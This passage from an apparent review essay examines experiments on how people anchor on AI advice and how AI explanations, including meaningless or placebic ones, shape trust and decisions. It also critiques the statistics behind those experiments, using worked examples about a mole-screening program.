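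Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the researchers set the time limit according to the AI's confidence. Participants had 25 seconds when its confidence was below 0.75 and 10 seconds otherwise. This experiment had 479 participants, and the AI had learned from only seven of the ten facts, so people had some knowledge that it lacked. One group also saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high". Rastogi and colleagues call this label an explanation, though it explains the time limit rather than the prediction.

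| Group | Correct on all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong and its confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time set by its confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time set by its confidence, label shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

On the cases in the right-hand column, the time rule alone gave people about seven more seconds than the fixed limit did, but raised their accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Based on the trend in the first experiment, the expected gain was seven or eight points. Adding the label raised accuracy on these cases by a further 6.3 points, but no group saw the label with a fixed time limit, so the label alone may have caused the whole improvement. Accuracy across all cases hardly differed between the groups.

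Without the label, the rule also lowered agreement with the AI's high-confidence answers to 84 percent, compared with about 88 percent in the groups with fixed or random time limits. The researchers suspect that setting long limits only for doubtful cases made the AI look worse than it was.

### Anchoring or sensible weighting?

People given 25 seconds and no AI were right on 61.8 percent of the cases in the right-hand column, compared with 37.5 percent when they had the same time and saw a wrong answer from the AI. Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that participants did badly because the researchers had misled them. Participants had read that the AI was 85 percent accurate and had then watched it perform at about that level, so its answers seemed highly informative, unlike a number from a wheel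 of fortune.

A small calculation supports the objection. Suppose a participant thinks a student will fail, knows that her own predictions are right about 62 percent of the time, and sees that the AI predicts a pass. If her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, and the AI's accuracy is 85 percent as stated, the odds that the AI is right are (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (0.38 ÷ 0.62), or about 3.5 to 1, so she should switch. If she had known that the AI was right on only about 60 percent of these cases, the odds would have been slightly below even. So a rational participant who believed the researchers would also have followed many wrong answers.

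The model that Rastogi and colleagues use to define anchoring has the same difficulty. In simplified form, a person's belief in an answer depends on three things:

belief ∝ (fit with the student's data)^α × (fit with the AI's prediction)^β × (prior expectation)^γ

A rational person has a β of 1, and an anchored person has a β above 1. Someone who believes the AI is 85 percent accurate and has a β of 1 treats its prediction as having odds of 5.7 to 1 of being right. Someone who believes it is 70 percent accurate starts with odds of 2.33 to 1, but a β of 2 squares them to 5.4 to 1. The two would behave almost identically, although only the second is biased. The experiments recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and that measure cannot distinguish the two.

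A better experiment would tell people the AI's true accuracy and ask them beforehand how often they expect the AI to be right and how often they expect to be right themselves. Researchers could then compare how often each person should follow the AI with how often they do. Another group would see the same answers but know that a coin toss had produced them, so any influence from those answers would have to be anchoring. Rastogi's design has none of these features. Its one useful comparison group, the people without an AI in the second experiment, worked under a single time limit. The experiments therefore show that wrong advice does harm, but not that people gave the AI more weight than their information justified. The researchers also didn't ask participants how accurate the AI was, so the experiments cannot show whether "85 percent" anchored people's estimates of its accuracy.

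Collins argues that people usually stray too far from good advice. In data from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), people who chose to use a forecasting model and could change ten of its forecasts made the results worse on average. Collins also cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people working with an AI usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The review is weaker support for the argument, because a team can do worse by accepting the AI's wrong answers as well as by rejecting its right ones.

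### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Researchers can vary a stated accuracy without lying about it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) built four models that were right on 60, 70, 90 and 95 percent of 500 held-out cases, then chose 40 other cases on which all four gave the same answers. Each case was a speed date, and the 1,994 participants predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. Before starting, each participant read one of the four accuracy figures or none. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then revise their own. After 20 cases, they all learned that the model had been right on 80 percent of them.

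Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more often than the others. The stated accuracy accounted for 3.6 percent of the variation in how often people agreed with the model before the feedback and 0.7 percent afterwards. For trust ratings, the share fell from 4.9 to 0.8 percent. Paying people for correct predictions made no detectable difference.

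The stated figure still had some influence, but that is not necessarily anchoring, because 20 cases are weak evidence compared with 500. Someone who pooled the two sets would estimate 89.6 percent accuracy if the stated figure was 90 percent, and 60.8 percent if it was 60 percent. By that standard, people gave the stated figure too little weight. But they knew only that it came from "a large data set", and they might reasonably have doubted that the speed dates in that set resembled the ones they saw.

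Two further experiments varied the feedback. In the first, 757 people read that the model's accuracy was either 60 or 90 percent. The stated figure had no detectable effect after they learned that the model had been right on 55 percent of the first 20 cases, but it still had an effect when the model had been right on all 20. The second experiment used 1,042 new participants and a wider gap, 50 or 90 percent, and the stated figure had an effect even after feedback of 55 percent. A model with 90 percent accuracy would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so people who had read "90 percent" had strong grounds to drop the figure. Their remaining trust is the best evidence of anchoring in the three experiments. But Yin and colleagues recorded agreement and trust ratings, not estimated percentages, so the results can't be used to calculate an anchoring index.

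### Adding confidence scores and explanations

Many systems show a confidence score for each answer as well as an overall accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the speed-dating task again and varied the model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and its general level of confidence. Participants with a more confident model rated its predictions as more likely to be correct, but they did not reliably follow it more often or report more trust in it. Stated and observed accuracy affected all of these measures. Measuring only how often people followed the model would have missed the effect of confidence on their beliefs.

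In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) showed stated accuracy, confidence and explanations on one screen. Their 288 participants decided whether to approve eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its 83 percent accuracy on test data. Four more groups also saw an explanation in the form of similar applicants, feature scores, an if-then rule, or changes to the application that would have reversed the prediction.

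The odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. High confidence was a poor guide in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen cases where the AI got two of the four high-confidence answers right and three of the four low-confidence ones. Rechkemmer and Yin may have found no reliable effect on whether people followed the model because each participant saw one that was generally confident or generally unconfident. A score that changes from case to case gives people a way to choose which answers to follow.

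None of the explanations detectably changed the influence of confidence. This is close to a test of amplification, since people saw high and low confidence numbers with and without explanations. But the test was not very sensitive, with about 48 people in each group and eight decisions per person, and high and low confidence appeared on different loan applications, which may have differed in other ways. Everyone who had the AI also saw the same 83 percent figure, so the experiment cannot show how strongly that figure anchored people or whether explanations changed its effect.

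### A rival to the seller's price

Haag and colleagues tested AI as a possible remedy for anchoring, whereas in the experiments so far it was the source of the possible anchor. Their two used-car experiments had 390 participants, and the main anchor was the seller's asking price. Estimates averaged about €10,925 with an asking price and €9,419 without one. Some participants also saw a traffic light from an AI that predicted fair prices. The light was green if the asking price was within 10 percent of the prediction, yellow if within 20 percent, and red beyond that.

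The researchers report that the light reduced anchoring on unfair prices, both alone and with feature scores. Their regression results are less encouraging. The table shows how much further from the asking price people's estimates were with an aid than without one. Negative numbers mean the estimates were closer.

| Asking price | Light only | Feature scores only | Light and feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
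| Fair (green) | −€1,917 | −€714 | −€2,659 |
| Moderate (yellow) | −€1,510 | −€318 | −€1,467 |
| Unfair (red) | +€459 | −€1,011 | +€114 |

A red light moved people's estimates away from the asking price by only €459, or €114 when they also saw feature scores, and the standard errors are over €800. The claim rests on a significant contrast between green and red lights, which comes mostly from green lights drawing people towards the asking price, a sensible response to being told the price was fair. So the light helped people judge when to rely on the price, but there is little evidence that it reduced the influence of an unfair one. For fairly priced cars, people who saw feature scores as well as the light were another €742 closer to the asking price than people who saw the light alone, but the standard error is about €900, so the difference may be due to chance.

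The experiments also included an unrelated advertisement with a price of €60,000. It raised the average estimate by about €1,000 when there was no asking price and had no detectable effect when there was one. The asking price seems to have displaced it as a reference point, and in principle an explanation could displace an asking price in the same way. For an Audi with an asking price of €22,690 and a predicted fair price of €16,652, the feature scores start from the average predicted price for its class, which gives a buyer another reference point that the seller did not choose. Scores that count against the car, perhaps for its mileage, also remind the buyer of facts that do not fit the asking price, which should reduce anchoring if it works through selective recall.

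The feature scores made estimates somewhat more accurate when there was no asking price (by €664, p = 0.059), but when there was one, they did not detectably reduce its effect on estimates. Haag and colleagues note that people find this kind of plot hard to read and suggest showing each contribution in euros. A class average could also become an anchor.

An explanation can counter an anchor only if it supports a different estimate. The feature scores came from an AI that had no part in setting the asking price. Ruth's heatmap comes from the same program as the answer "benign" and supports that answer, so it could strengthen the answer's effect as an anchor. If the anchor is the makers' stated accuracy of 85 percent, the program's record on similar moles, such as 12 right out of 20, could help counter it.

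### AI summaries before and after reviews

The position of AI text on a page can also matter. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from September 2026 in which 278 people saw four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted each other. After each step, participants rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales.

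The AI summary moved product ratings about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. Averaged over summaries and reviews, ratings moved 0.25 points further, and willingness to buy 0.22 points further, when the summary came first. In an exploratory analysis, the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

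Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on the source they see first, but Collins's objection applies here too. Someone who has just read some reviews should learn little from a summary of them, and has reason to distrust a summary that contradicts them. Reviews read after a summary add new detail, so it makes sense that they still influence the reader.

The ratings also measured opinions of cameras and dog leashes, not of the AI. Participants ranked the AI summaries, reviews and descriptions by helpfulness, and they put the summary above the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases. The summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28 percent of cases, so they may have underestimated its influence. They were not asked how accurate they thought the summaries were.

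## Explanations that look sensible, senseless or empty

Even without an anchor, people may judge an AI system by the quality of its reasons as well as by how often it is right. They might also be impressed that it gives reasons at all. To test this, researchers keep the system's answers the same and change only the explanations shown with them.

### Cats, dogs and red boxes

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students the output of a fictitious program that supposedly told cats from dogs. The researchers chose the labels themselves so that either 28 or 38 of the 40 photographs (70 or 95 percent) were labeled correctly. Some participants saw hand-drawn red boxes highlighting the animal's eyes, ears, snout or paws. Others saw boxes over background trees or a nondescript patch of fur, and a third group saw no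 boxes. Before the experiment, 14 people rated the highlights, and the researchers redrew or dropped any highlight that fewer than 80 percent of the ratings placed in the intended category.

Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so participants could see every mistake the system made. They also had to say whether they agreed with each label. They then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. The researchers used the share participants expected it to get right as an indirect measure of perceived accuracy. Afterwards, participants estimated its accuracy directly, from 0 to 100 percent.

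Senseless highlights lowered both the predictions and the direct estimates. The type of highlight had a larger effect on the predictions (F = 12.29) than on the direct estimates (F = 4.48). Both effects are significant at the 5 percent level, which requires an F value above about 3.2 with three groups of this size. People who had seen senseless highlights predicted fewer correct answers than either of the other groups, but on the direct estimates the paper reports a significant difference only between senseless highlights and none. If the other two groups gave about equal answers, the F values imply that the senseless group was roughly 1.4 standard deviations below them on the predictions and 0.8 below on the direct estimates.

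Sensible highlights did not raise estimates above those of people who saw no highlights. But with about 20 people for each type of highlight, only a rise of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more would have been statistically significant, and the system was right 95 percent of the time, so people had almost no room to overestimate it. The result makes a large inflation unlikely when people can check every answer. It is only weak evidence against a small inflation, or against inflation of any size on tasks where people can't check.

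The procedure may have strengthened the effect of the senseless highlights. Participants had to rate how well each of 40 highlights explained its label, so they could hardly ignore a box drawn around a tree, whereas a user in a hurry might not look at it. The two measures also aren't independent. Participants gave their direct estimates just after making 50 predictions, and someone who had predicted many failures would probably give a low percentage.

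Nourani and colleagues' analysis can't support their conclusion that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than its past results. They compared errors, calculated as each person's estimate of the system's accuracy minus its true accuracy, which removed the 25-point difference between the two systems before any comparison. People without highlights made errors close to zero at both levels of accuracy, so their estimates had closely followed the system's record.

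The low estimates were also not clearly mistakes. There was no real system to run on the 50 new photographs, so the researchers used the accuracy on the first 40 as the benchmark. But a real classifier that recognised dogs by the trees behind them might well do worse on new photographs. Forty cases are also limited evidence, since 28 right answers out of 40 leave the usual margin of error at about 14 percentage points either way. A careful person could therefore have given the strange highlights some weight. The experiment shows that people do so and that the effect is large, but it has no standard for how much weight would have been right.

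### Reasons that resemble one's own

Users probably judge the system by comparing its apparent reasons with their own. Ruth would inspect the edge of a mole, so the program seems to work as she does if the red patch lies there. If the patch lies on bare skin in the corner of the photograph, she can't see how the program could have reached the right answer except by luck, and she expects it to fail on other photographs. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, calls an explanation plausible when it fits what a particular person expects in a particular context.

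This could also explain the one-sided result with cats and dogs. People who see a program label a dog correctly may already assume that it based the label on the dog. They would then learn nothing new from a box around the snout, but a box around a tree would contradict their assumption.

Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness, however. Suppose that doctors had placed a ruler beside most of the malignant moles in the program's training photographs, and the program had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. A faithful heatmap would highlight the ruler. Ruth would find this absurd, but it would be useful, because it would show her that the program may miss cancers in photographs without a ruler. In the cat-and-dog experiment, by contrast, participants rated the boxes over the eyes and ears as good explanations of the labels, but a researcher had drawn the boxes, and they reflected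 no computation.

A faithful heatmap could also lead Ruth to underestimate a good program. If the program relied on a real sign of cancer that dermatologists don't use, the heatmap would look odd to her.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested faithful explanations from working classifiers. The 286 participants who remained after exclusions labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets with a classifier's labels and could change their answers. The classifiers were right on 97, 76 or 3 percent of tweets. Some participants saw the four words that had contributed most to each label highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and others saw no highlights. To check faithfulness, the researchers reran the classifiers on only the highlighted words. The label stayed the same at least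 97 percent of the time with the faithful highlights, compared with 72 to 77 percent with the random ones.

The table shows average trust, measured with a 19-item questionnaire, and how often people switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one when they had the chance.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
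| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

Highlights did not raise reported trust in any of the three classifiers, and even faithful highlights lowered trust in the best one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect human-like reasoning and are disappointed when a classifier relies on words it picked up from statistical patterns. For the middle classifier, only highlighting random words lowered trust, much as senseless boxes lowered estimates of the cat-and-dog system. The researchers also conclude that explanations can't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. But participants could easily tell that this one was bad, because it was wrong on nearly every tweet and they had already labelled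 the same tweets themselves.

People with faithful highlights reported less trust in the best classifier than people without highlights, but they switched to its wrong label more often, 36 percent of the time against 6. The paper reports this difference as significant, although it rests on very few decisions. A classifier that is 97 percent accurate makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had at most about one chance to switch to a wrong label, and each group had only about 30 participants.

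### Explanations with nothing in them

If explanations can make people follow a system without improving their opinion of it, what an explanation says may matter less than whether one is given. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz. A researcher approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. Some were given no reason, some were told that the researcher was in a rush, and some were given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages, 60 percent of people agreed without a reason, 93 percent with the empty reason and 94 percent with the real one. When the request was larger, the empty reason no longer helped, and the real one worked better.

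Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people with a background in computing to create a diet plan for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw what the researchers call placebic explanations, which are worded like reasons but contain no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

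The empty explanations seem to have increased people's trust in the algorithm and their sense of understanding it. All ten people who saw them agreed that the algorithm provided truthful information, compared with eight who saw real explanations and three who saw none. Eight of the ten said they felt they understood how the app processed the data, although it had told them nothing about this, compared with two in the group without explanations. Real explanations still did better on the most direct question, which asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations". The median answer on a five-point scale was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones.

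For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. By a standard exact test, a split of four to none in groups of ten would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The empty explanation for the meals also contained some information, because it told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result. The four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to wording that merely looked like a reason. The real explanations included the system's certainty, and the four people who chose the salad in that group said they did so because the certainty was high.

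Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because their groups were small, and they say only that empty explanations "may" produce similar trust to real ones. They didn't ask participants how accurate the app was. The closest measure was the statement about truthful information, where the difference between ten out of ten people and three out of ten is hard to attribute to chance.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

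A person who can give reasons for a decision usually knows something about the subject, and users may assume the same of software. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations make an AI seem more competent and so lead people to follow its wrong advice. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw how much a few features of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The model was originally 98 percent accurate, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that half of its answers in the experiment were wrong. Participants received no feedback.

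After the task, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which explanations increase perceived transparency, which then affects how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one. By this account, transparency has one helpful effect and two harmful ones:

−0.26 (direct effect) + 0.21 (through trust in the AI's competence) + 0.22 (through responsibility placed on the AI) = 0.17

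Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can degrade decisions by making the AI seem competent and responsible. But the experiment randomised only the explanations. Participants reported their opinions of the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility at the end, so the causation could run the other way. Someone who had deferred to the AI several times might justify this afterwards by calling it competent, and someone who thought it competent might also call it transparent.

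Directly comparing people who saw explanations with people who did not avoids this problem, and it shows a much weaker relationship. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.097 with trust in the AI's competence and at 0.105 with following wrong advice. Neither correlation is significant, since with 200 people the threshold is about 0.14. They correspond to about 0.3 points on the seven-point competence scale and about 0.3 extra wrong switches in twelve decisions. Explanations may have made the AI seem slightly more competent, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

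In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect on behaviour but none on perceived competence. They gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants, each with an AI's score for how well the applicant suited the job. Three scores were accurate, and the researchers had lowered the other three by 40 percent. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

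The charts for the wrong scores were wrong in the same direction as the scores. One chart showed the final grade counting heavily against an applicant whose CV listed an above-average grade, and English skills counting against the same applicant, who spoke fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that people would compare the chart with the CV, notice that the system had not done what they expected (an "expectation violation") and move away from its score.

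People noticed the wrong scores, and their own ratings differed more from those than from the accurate scores. But people with charts were no more likely to say that a score had surprised them, and their ratings stayed closer to the wrong scores than those of people without charts (p = 0.006). The charts made no detectable difference when the scores were accurate, but they made people feel that they understood the system better, with an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, against 2.58 without charts.

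Perceived competence hardly differed between the groups. Its correlation with seeing charts was −0.04, and the confidence interval allows a rise of at most about 0.2 standard deviations. So the charts increased the influence of wrong scores without making the system look noticeably more competent. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that simply having an explanation persuaded people. Their design can't distinguish this from an effect of the charts' content, because no group saw an empty explanation, and each chart gave specific, though false, reasons for the low score.

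These results come closer than those of the used-car or loan experiments to showing that explanations amplify an anchor. The researchers propose that the score anchored people's ratings, and they showed people both accurate and lowered scores, with or without explanations. However, the analysis was exploratory, the ratings concerned the applicants rather than the AI, and the charts added misleading evidence. People who moved towards a low score because a chart indicated that the applicant had poor English were misinformed rather than anchored.

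### Results that count against a competence signal

The largest experiment on whether explanations increase trust found no general rise. Zhang, Genc and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of AI Explanations on Human Perceptions of Patient-Facing AI-Powered Healthcare Systems*, asked 3,423 online workers to decide, with help from an AI, whether a passage from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Telling people how well the model performed increased their trust and made its output seem more useful. Explaining individual predictions made the system easier to understand but did not reliably increase trust, and when the model was weak, people trusted it less as more information was disclosed. With so many participants, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of even a tenth of a standard deviation, though an average could still hide opposite effects for good and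 weak models.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) analysed what appears to be the same experiment, together with 882 people who had no AI. The explanations named the words behind the prediction, such as "normal" and "clear". Each person judged only one sentence, so nobody could learn from experience how good the system was. If the presence of a reason were enough to suggest competence, this setting should have favoured that effect.

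These explanations improved people's answers. When the researchers took the majority answer for each sentence, the odds that it was right were about 1.5 times as high with explanations as without. On sentences where the AI was right but most people without an AI had been wrong, accuracy was 88.9 percent with explanations and 76.4 percent without. Genc and colleagues report that explanations help more when people's unaided judgement is wrong, but the difference between the effects is only slightly larger than its standard error. Their main result is better supported. Explanations led people to make better use of the AI in this task but worse use of it in the job applicant task, and didn't reliably raise their opinion of it in either.

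Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a model by exposing an objectionable reason for its output. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw explanations from a directly biased model were less inclined to feel that it worked well, although most ratings of trust in it did not change. Results for physicians are also mixed. Of seven medical imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four linked explanations with greater trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive.

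### When presence alone seems to matter

The photocopier experiment suggests that people accept empty reasons when little is at stake. The nutrition app study fits this, since choosing lunch for an imaginary mother carries no risk, and Eiband and colleagues say that high-risk decisions, such as medical ones, still need testing. People with something to lose probably pay attention to the explanation and respond to its content. In the cat-and-dog experiment, people had to pay attention because they rated every highlight, and a bad explanation was worse than none.

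Being unable to check an AI's answers does not seem to be enough for explanations to raise people's opinion of it. The participants who valued cars found the task difficult and never learned whether they were right, and the people who read radiology reports saw only one case. Explanations did not clearly raise opinions of the AI in either experiment. An empty explanation, such as "The algorithm takes your age into account", may raise opinions more than a real one because it gives people nothing to disagree with, whereas a box around a tree can look wrong.

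In the tweet and job-applicant experiments, explanations led people towards wrong answers while trust fell or stayed the same. People may have found a particular answer more convincing, or felt less need to check it, without thinking the system any more capable.

The experiments compared here differ in many other ways, including the task, the participants and the form of the explanation. Eiband and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. In the job-applicant experiment, for instance, a third group could have read that the score "is based on the applicant's details". If that group had also stayed close to the wrong scores, the presence of an explanation would have been enough to produce the effect. If only the people with bar charts had done so, the false details in the charts would have been responsible.

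## Explanations that confirm what users already believe

If users learn more from explanations they agree with, explanations could entrench what they already think about the subject, and perhaps about the AI. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments, one with the public and one with property professionals, that tested whether explanations entrench users' beliefs about the subject.

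### Lending money to strangers

In the first experiment, 607 people played an investment game for real money. In each round they could keep 10 units or lend them to a borrower. If they lent, they ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were people from an earlier study who had already decided whether to repay. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

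Participants first made ten lending decisions alone, then 20 about new borrowers with an AI's prediction on the screen. Some also saw an explanation made with a common method called LIME, which used coloured bars to show how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Finally, everyone judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI. Nobody learned the results along the way. The researchers inferred people's beliefs by calculating how strongly each trait predicted whether they would lend.

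At the start, people gave agreeableness by far the most weight, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the prediction. The bars for competitiveness and patience matched the direction of people's existing beliefs. The table shows how explanations changed the weight people gave each trait, compared with showing predictions alone.

| Trait | Contribution shown by the bars | Change with the bars visible | Change after the AI was gone |
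|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strongly against repayment | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | Strongly for repayment | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −44.7% | Not significant |

People therefore dropped the one lesson that didn't match their beliefs and kept the others. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but the bars for competitiveness and patience were also the long ones, and people may remember long bars better than short ones. A long bar that contradicted a strong belief could have separated the two accounts, but the experiment had none.

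The explanations also led to worse decisions. With the AI's help, people who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for people who saw only predictions. After the AI was gone, the figures were 56.5 and 62.7 percent, although the groups had started at the same level. Much of the gap came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5 percent of the time, and people without them 21.2 percent. These borrowers repaid about as often as the rest (77.4 against 79.8 percent). But because so many borrowers repaid, anything that made people more cautious would have lowered their scores, whether or not it involved confirmation bias.

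### Pricing apartments

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Its 153 participants had worked in the German property industry for 13.8 years on average. They estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. For each feature, they moved a slider to show how many euros it added to or took off the price, and rated their confidence.

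Participants then priced eight more apartments. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's predicted prices, and a third also saw SHAP scores giving each feature's contribution in euros. Afterwards they all set the sliders again without help. Their beliefs had changed by an average of €166 in the group without AI, €165 in the group with predictions alone and €299 in the group with explanations.

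To see where the beliefs had moved, the researchers treated each later belief as a mixture of two things:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

An *a* of 1 means the expert learned nothing from the explanation, and an *a* of 0 means the expert adopted it completely. In the regression, which estimates the two weights separately, the weight on earlier beliefs was about 0.78 for experts working alone and 0.24 lower for those who saw explanations. So explanations reduced the influence of earlier beliefs overall, which is the opposite of amplifying an anchor if an expert's own belief counts as one.

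The weakening was uneven. The researchers counted an explanation as agreeing with an expert if it showed the feature moving the price in the direction the expert thought it did. This happened in about half of cases. The table shows how much weight experts gave to the explanations.

| Experts' earlier beliefs | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
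| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Experts learned from explanations that contradicted their beliefs, but gave them about two thirds of the weight they gave to explanations that agreed. Confidence seems to have mattered only when an explanation disagreed with the expert. The gap in weight between agreeing and disagreeing explanations is statistically significant for confident beliefs and not for tentative ones. However, the difference between those two gaps is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the role of confidence is less certain than it appears from the table.

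Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational person would give the same weight to explanations that confirm their beliefs and explanations that contradict them. That holds only if the person considers the AI equally reliable in both cases. Someone who is sure that balconies raise prices has some reason to suspect an error when the model lowers a prediction because of a balcony. This reasonable doubt would also be strongest among confident experts. To separate it from confirmation bias, the researchers would have needed to ask experts after each explanation how reliable they thought the AI was. They asked about trust only once, after all eight apartments, and did not use the answers in their analysis of agreement and disagreement.

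### A different city without the AI

Finally, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different property market. They did this without the AI, and the researchers had not trained it on any Chemnitz data.

| Group | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
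| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown a difference of about €1,265 between such districts. Experts who had seen them applied a gap more than twice as large in a city where they had no evidence that the pattern held. The estimates are rough, because each expert priced one apartment and each figure in the table comes from about 25 people at most. The effect of explanations was significant at the 5 percent level where there were few Green voters, but only at the 10 percent level where there were many. The experts' prices were also not detectably less accurate than those of the other groups.

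### From beliefs about apartments to beliefs about the AI

Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs about borrowers and apartments, so the claim that explanations also reinforce beliefs about what an AI can do is an inference. The one measure they reported of beliefs about the AI showed no effect. In the first experiment, people expected the AI to be right 71.8 percent of the time with explanations and 70.6 percent without, and its true accuracy was 69.3 percent. This is weak evidence against the inference because participants had been told how the AI performed on test data and may have relied on that.

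If the mole program's first heatmap marked a ragged edge that Ruth would also have marked, for example, she would credit the program with some medical knowledge. If the next heatmap marked plain skin, she would blame a poor photograph. After several more of each kind, she would trust the program more than the heatmaps justify.

Separate studies support some of these steps. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that people favoured explanations they could readily accept based on what they already knew or believed, such as income as a reason for a loan decision. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement, though this concerns advice, not explanations. The property experts discounted what they disagreed with. None of these studies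 followed the whole sequence through to an estimate of the AI's ability.

A small calculation shows how much the discounting could matter. Suppose a good program produces a sensible heatmap two times in three, and a poor program one time in three. A sensible heatmap then doubles the odds that the program is good, and a strange one halves them. Ruth starts out 60 percent sure that it is good, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and sees six heatmaps, alternately sensible and strange. If she weights them equally, the three doublings and three halvings cancel out:

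1.5 × 2³ ÷ 2³ = 1.5, or 60 percent

If she gives the strange ones half weight, each divides the odds by the square root of 2 (about 1.41) instead of by 2:

1.5 × 2³ ÷ 1.41³ ≈ 4.2, or 81 percent

Omar starts out 40 percent sure and gives the sensible heatmaps half weight because they contradict him. He ends at 19 percent. The same six heatmaps have widened the gap between the two users from 20 points to 62. The half weight is invented, but it falls between two figures for the property experts, who gave disagreeing explanations about two thirds as much weight as agreeing ones overall, and about one third as much when their beliefs were confident.

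Biased weighting can also produce a primacy effect. Lena starts with no opinion and gives half weight to whatever contradicts her current view. She ends at 74 percent if she sees the three sensible heatmaps first and at 26 percent if she sees the three strange ones first. With equal weighting, she would end at 50 percent in either order.

A strange heatmap could be the fault of the heatmap and not the program, as Ruth might object, but an unfaithful heatmap can also highlight a ragged edge by luck. Her doubt would justify discounting only the strange heatmaps if unfaithful ones usually looked strange.

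### Explanations that contradict professionals at work

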